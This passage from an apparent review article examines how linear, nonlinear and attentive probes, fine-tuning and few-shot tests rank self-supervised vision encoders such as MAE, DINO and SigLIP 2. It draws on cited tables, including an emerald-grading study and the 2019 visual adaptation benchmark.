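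Averaging a model's features before probing can lower the score even when the probe is nonlinear. In *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025), an audio study, a nonlinear probe on the averaged features of a frozen masked autoencoder reached a mean average precision of only about 15%. A probe that used the full grid of features reached 50%, close to the 55% from fine-tuning. Averaging had therefore removed much of what the classifier needed, or at least made it very hard to recover.

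Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, instead attribute MAE's gap mainly to its architecture. Their evidence is that DINO and MoCo v3 also gain more from fine-tuning with a transformer than with a ResNet-50. Architecture probably contributes, but it cannot explain the difference in the table above, where all four networks have the same architecture and MAE's gap is almost three times as large as DINO's.

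### A test on 37 emeralds

Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, compared linear and nonlinear probes on grading emeralds by their inclusions, the flaws visible inside the stone. They had only 37 labelled photographs: 21 of clean stones, 9 of moderately included ones and 7 of heavily included ones.

All four encoders were frozen base-sized vision transformers. The researchers trained each probe on 36 images, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every image. The scores are AUROCs averaged over the three grades, and an AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. XGBoost and random forest are nonlinear classifiers that combine many decision trees.

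| Features | Logistic regression | Linear support vector machine | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 0.768 | 0.739 | 0.604 | 0.713 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.735 | 0.697 | 0.706 | 0.596 |
| MAE | 0.636 | 0.551 | 0.713 | 0.603 |
| DINOv3 | 0.625 | 0.530 | 0.470 | 0.497 |
| Random numbers | 0.474 | 0.434 | 0.689 | 0.403 |

MAE has the best XGBoost score, which Hackett and colleagues interpret as a sign that its features contain information linear probes miss. But XGBoost scored almost as well on random numbers, which contain no information about emeralds. MAE also did slightly worse with a random forest than with logistic regression. The XGBoost result is consistent with the ImageNet findings but adds little support for them.

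DINOv3 did poorly with every probe. This is surprising given its high scores on other collections, including the nearly identical objects in *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026), where it was far ahead of MAE. Perhaps its features are unsuited to emeralds, but 37 images are too few to show this with confidence. Even the supervised encoder's logistic regression classified only 22 stones correctly, one more than labelling every stone clean would have. The encoders were also pretrained on different images, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the pretraining objective.

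### Do linear probes rank encoders correctly?

*A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) compared 18 methods on 19 tasks, with 1,000 labelled images per task. Fine-tuning a supervised ResNet-50 gave an average of 65.6%, which was 8.3 points higher than the 57.3% from a linear classifier on its frozen features.

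Some rankings also reversed with fine-tuning. Features from an image-generating network beat those from two self-supervised methods, solving jigsaw puzzles and predicting the relative positions of patches, when tested with linear classifiers, but both self-supervised methods were clearly better when fine-tuned. Zhai and colleagues called linear evaluation "a poor proxy" for how well pretraining reduces the need for labels. The methods they tested are now old, but later work on masked prediction found similar reversals.

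One example comes from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (a different group from the one that studied projection heads). They compared MoCo v3 and MAE on a transformer with only 5.7 million parameters:

| Collection | Labelled training images | MoCo v3, linear | MAE, linear | MoCo v3, fine-tuned | MAE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
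| Flowers | 2,000 | 93.2% | 48.9% | 94.8% | 85.8% |
| Aircraft | 7,000 | 44.8% | 12.8% | 73.7% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 73.4% | 31.0% | 83.9% | 78.9% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 438,000 | 36.2% | 1.4% | 54.5% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 62.1% | 23.3% | 76.8% | 78.0% |

After fine-tuning, MAE overtakes MoCo v3 on only the two largest collections. On the smaller ones, MoCo v3 still leads, as it does under the linear probe, but by a smaller margin.

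To find out why, the researchers kept only the first few pretrained blocks, gave the rest random weights, and fine-tuned the network. On ImageNet, these early blocks provided most of the benefit of pretraining. On small datasets, the later blocks mattered more, presumably because there were too few labels to relearn them. MAE is weak in these later blocks, which matters most when labels are scarce.

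Marks and colleagues scored 26 self-supervised networks on ImageNet in several ways and checked how well each resulting ranking predicted the rankings on 11 other datasets. The rank correlation, averaged over the ways of testing on the other datasets, was 0.85 for linear probes and 0.84 for nearest neighbours. Fine-tuning on all of ImageNet's labels was a weaker predictor.

With a correlation of 0.85, about one in six pairs of encoders would still be ranked in the wrong order if the scores follow a normal distribution.

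For datasets that share few or no categories with ImageNet, the correlations with nearest-neighbour scores were:

| Score on ImageNet | Rank correlation with nearest-neighbour scores on new datasets |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.96 |
| Linear probe | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning with all labels | 0.62 |

Linear probes predicted fine-tuned accuracy on new datasets better than full fine-tuning on ImageNet did, but fine-tuning with 10% of ImageNet's labels was the best predictor.

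Marks and colleagues tested only category recognition, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with those of Zhai and colleagues. Zhai and colleagues also included medical and satellite images, counting and depth, and found that linear probing and fine-tuning often ranked models differently on such tasks. Linear probes may therefore be a good guide to performance on other category tests but not to visual ability in general.

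### Is readily usable information what matters?

Defenders of probing can reply that it measures what an encoder makes readily usable. People who cannot retrain the weights, or who have only a few labels, cannot use information that only fine-tuning could extract. Many users are in this position because fine-tuning the largest encoders is increasingly impractical.

The reply is convincing when labels are very scarce. In tests by Tian and colleagues, a frozen encoder with five labelled images in total outperformed an earlier fine-tuned network with the same architecture. The small-transformer results also support the reply, because linear probes ranked MAE and MoCo v3 correctly on the small datasets.

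The argument for using a linear probe instead of fine-tuning is less convincing when more labels are available. In the 2019 benchmark, where each task had 1,000 labelled images, fine-tuning already scored eight points higher on average than a linear probe. That is few images compared with ImageNet, but many more than a typical few-shot test uses.

A frozen encoder can also be evaluated with a nonlinear probe. An attentive probe leaves the encoder unchanged and scores eight points higher than a linear probe on a base-sized MAE, at least with all of ImageNet's labels. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) uses an attentive probe for its main classification results because its encoder produces no single summary of the image for a linear probe to use. However, Bär and colleagues found that a more flexible probe may not have enough data to learn from with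 one image per category.

A few-shot linear score is a reasonable measure of how useful an encoder will be for recognising categories from a handful of labelled images, but a poor one of how much the encoder has learned. In particular, it can understate how much encoders trained with masked prediction have learned.

### Position, depth and counting

A few-shot category test does not measure how well an encoder captures information unrelated to the category. Suppose one feature records an object's horizontal position, and objects of both categories are equally likely to appear anywhere. With exact centroids, both categories would have the same value for this feature, so the centroid rule would give it zero weight. Deleting it would then leave the score unchanged, even though a robot would need it to reach for the object.

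The 2019 benchmark shows how differently pretraining can affect such tasks. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning with 1,000 labelled images. The last column gives results for a network that also learned to predict how far each image had been rotated.

| Task | Random starting weights | ImageNet labels | ImageNet labels and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 48.0% | 90.4% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.4% | 48.9% | 42.6% |
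| Counting objects | 66.0% | 78.8% | 96.2% |
| Distance of objects | 59.2% | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Position of a shape | 88.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Height of the camera | 79.1% | 57.8% | 53.6% |

Pretraining on labels nearly doubles accuracy on pet breeds, barely changes it on distance and position, and greatly lowers it on the camera task. Adding the self-supervised task lowers accuracy on both category tests but raises it by 17 points on counting, so a reader who ranked the networks by category tests alone would choose the wrong one for counting. The last four tasks use images of simple shapes or artificial objects instead of everyday scenes, so some of the difference may come from the style of the images rather than the task itself.

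Frozen features show similar differences. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) trained probes to estimate the depth of every point in a photograph. DINOv2's features gave accurate, detailed depth maps. CLIP's and MAE's features gave blurry maps that seemed to rely on rough rules, such as floors being close to the camera, even though CLIP is much better than MAE at recognising categories with a linear probe.

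An encoder can also record positional information that is of little use. Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, found that some of the strongest directions of variation in masked-prediction features indicate whether a patch is on the left or right, or at the top or bottom, of the image. The pattern appears even in images of random noise, so it reflects the patch's place in the grid rather than the location of any object. Suppressing these directions improved nearest-neighbour classification from patch features.

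### Recognition by background

A classifier can get the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose 90% of heron photographs in a collection show water, and 10% of pheasant photographs do. A rule that calls all birds near water herons and all others pheasants is right 90% of the time without using anything about the birds, but it mislabels every heron on a lawn. Test images normally come from the same collection as the support images, so this rule gets a high few-shot score.

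Ericsson and colleagues suspected something similar when their supervised network responded mainly to the sky around aircraft. *Which Dwarf Is This?* estimates how much of each encoder's accuracy depends on a less obvious cue, the photographer.

The attentive-probing study replaced the probe's learned attention maps, one at a time, with maps that gave every patch equal weight. Accuracy fell most when the replaced map had focused on the labelled object, so much of the probe's accuracy came from the object itself. But that probe was trained on all of ImageNet's labels. With five images per category, a classifier has much less evidence that the background is unreliable.

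A more direct test is to change one cue and leave the rest of the image alone. Hackett and colleagues did this by painting dark deposits into photographs of the 21 clean emeralds, keeping each stone's outline, lighting and background the same. They then checked how often a logistic-regression probe stopped calling the stone clean:

| Encoder | Stones given a new grade |
|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 8 of 21 |
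| ImageNet labels | 4 of 21 |
| DINOv3 | 1 of 21 |
| MAE | 0 of 21 |

The supervised encoder scored highest with this kind of probe, but the probe changed its grade for only four of the altered stones. The probe may have relied partly on other properties that differ between grades, such as colour. The painted deposits may also have been too faint, or too unlike natural inclusions, to change the grade.
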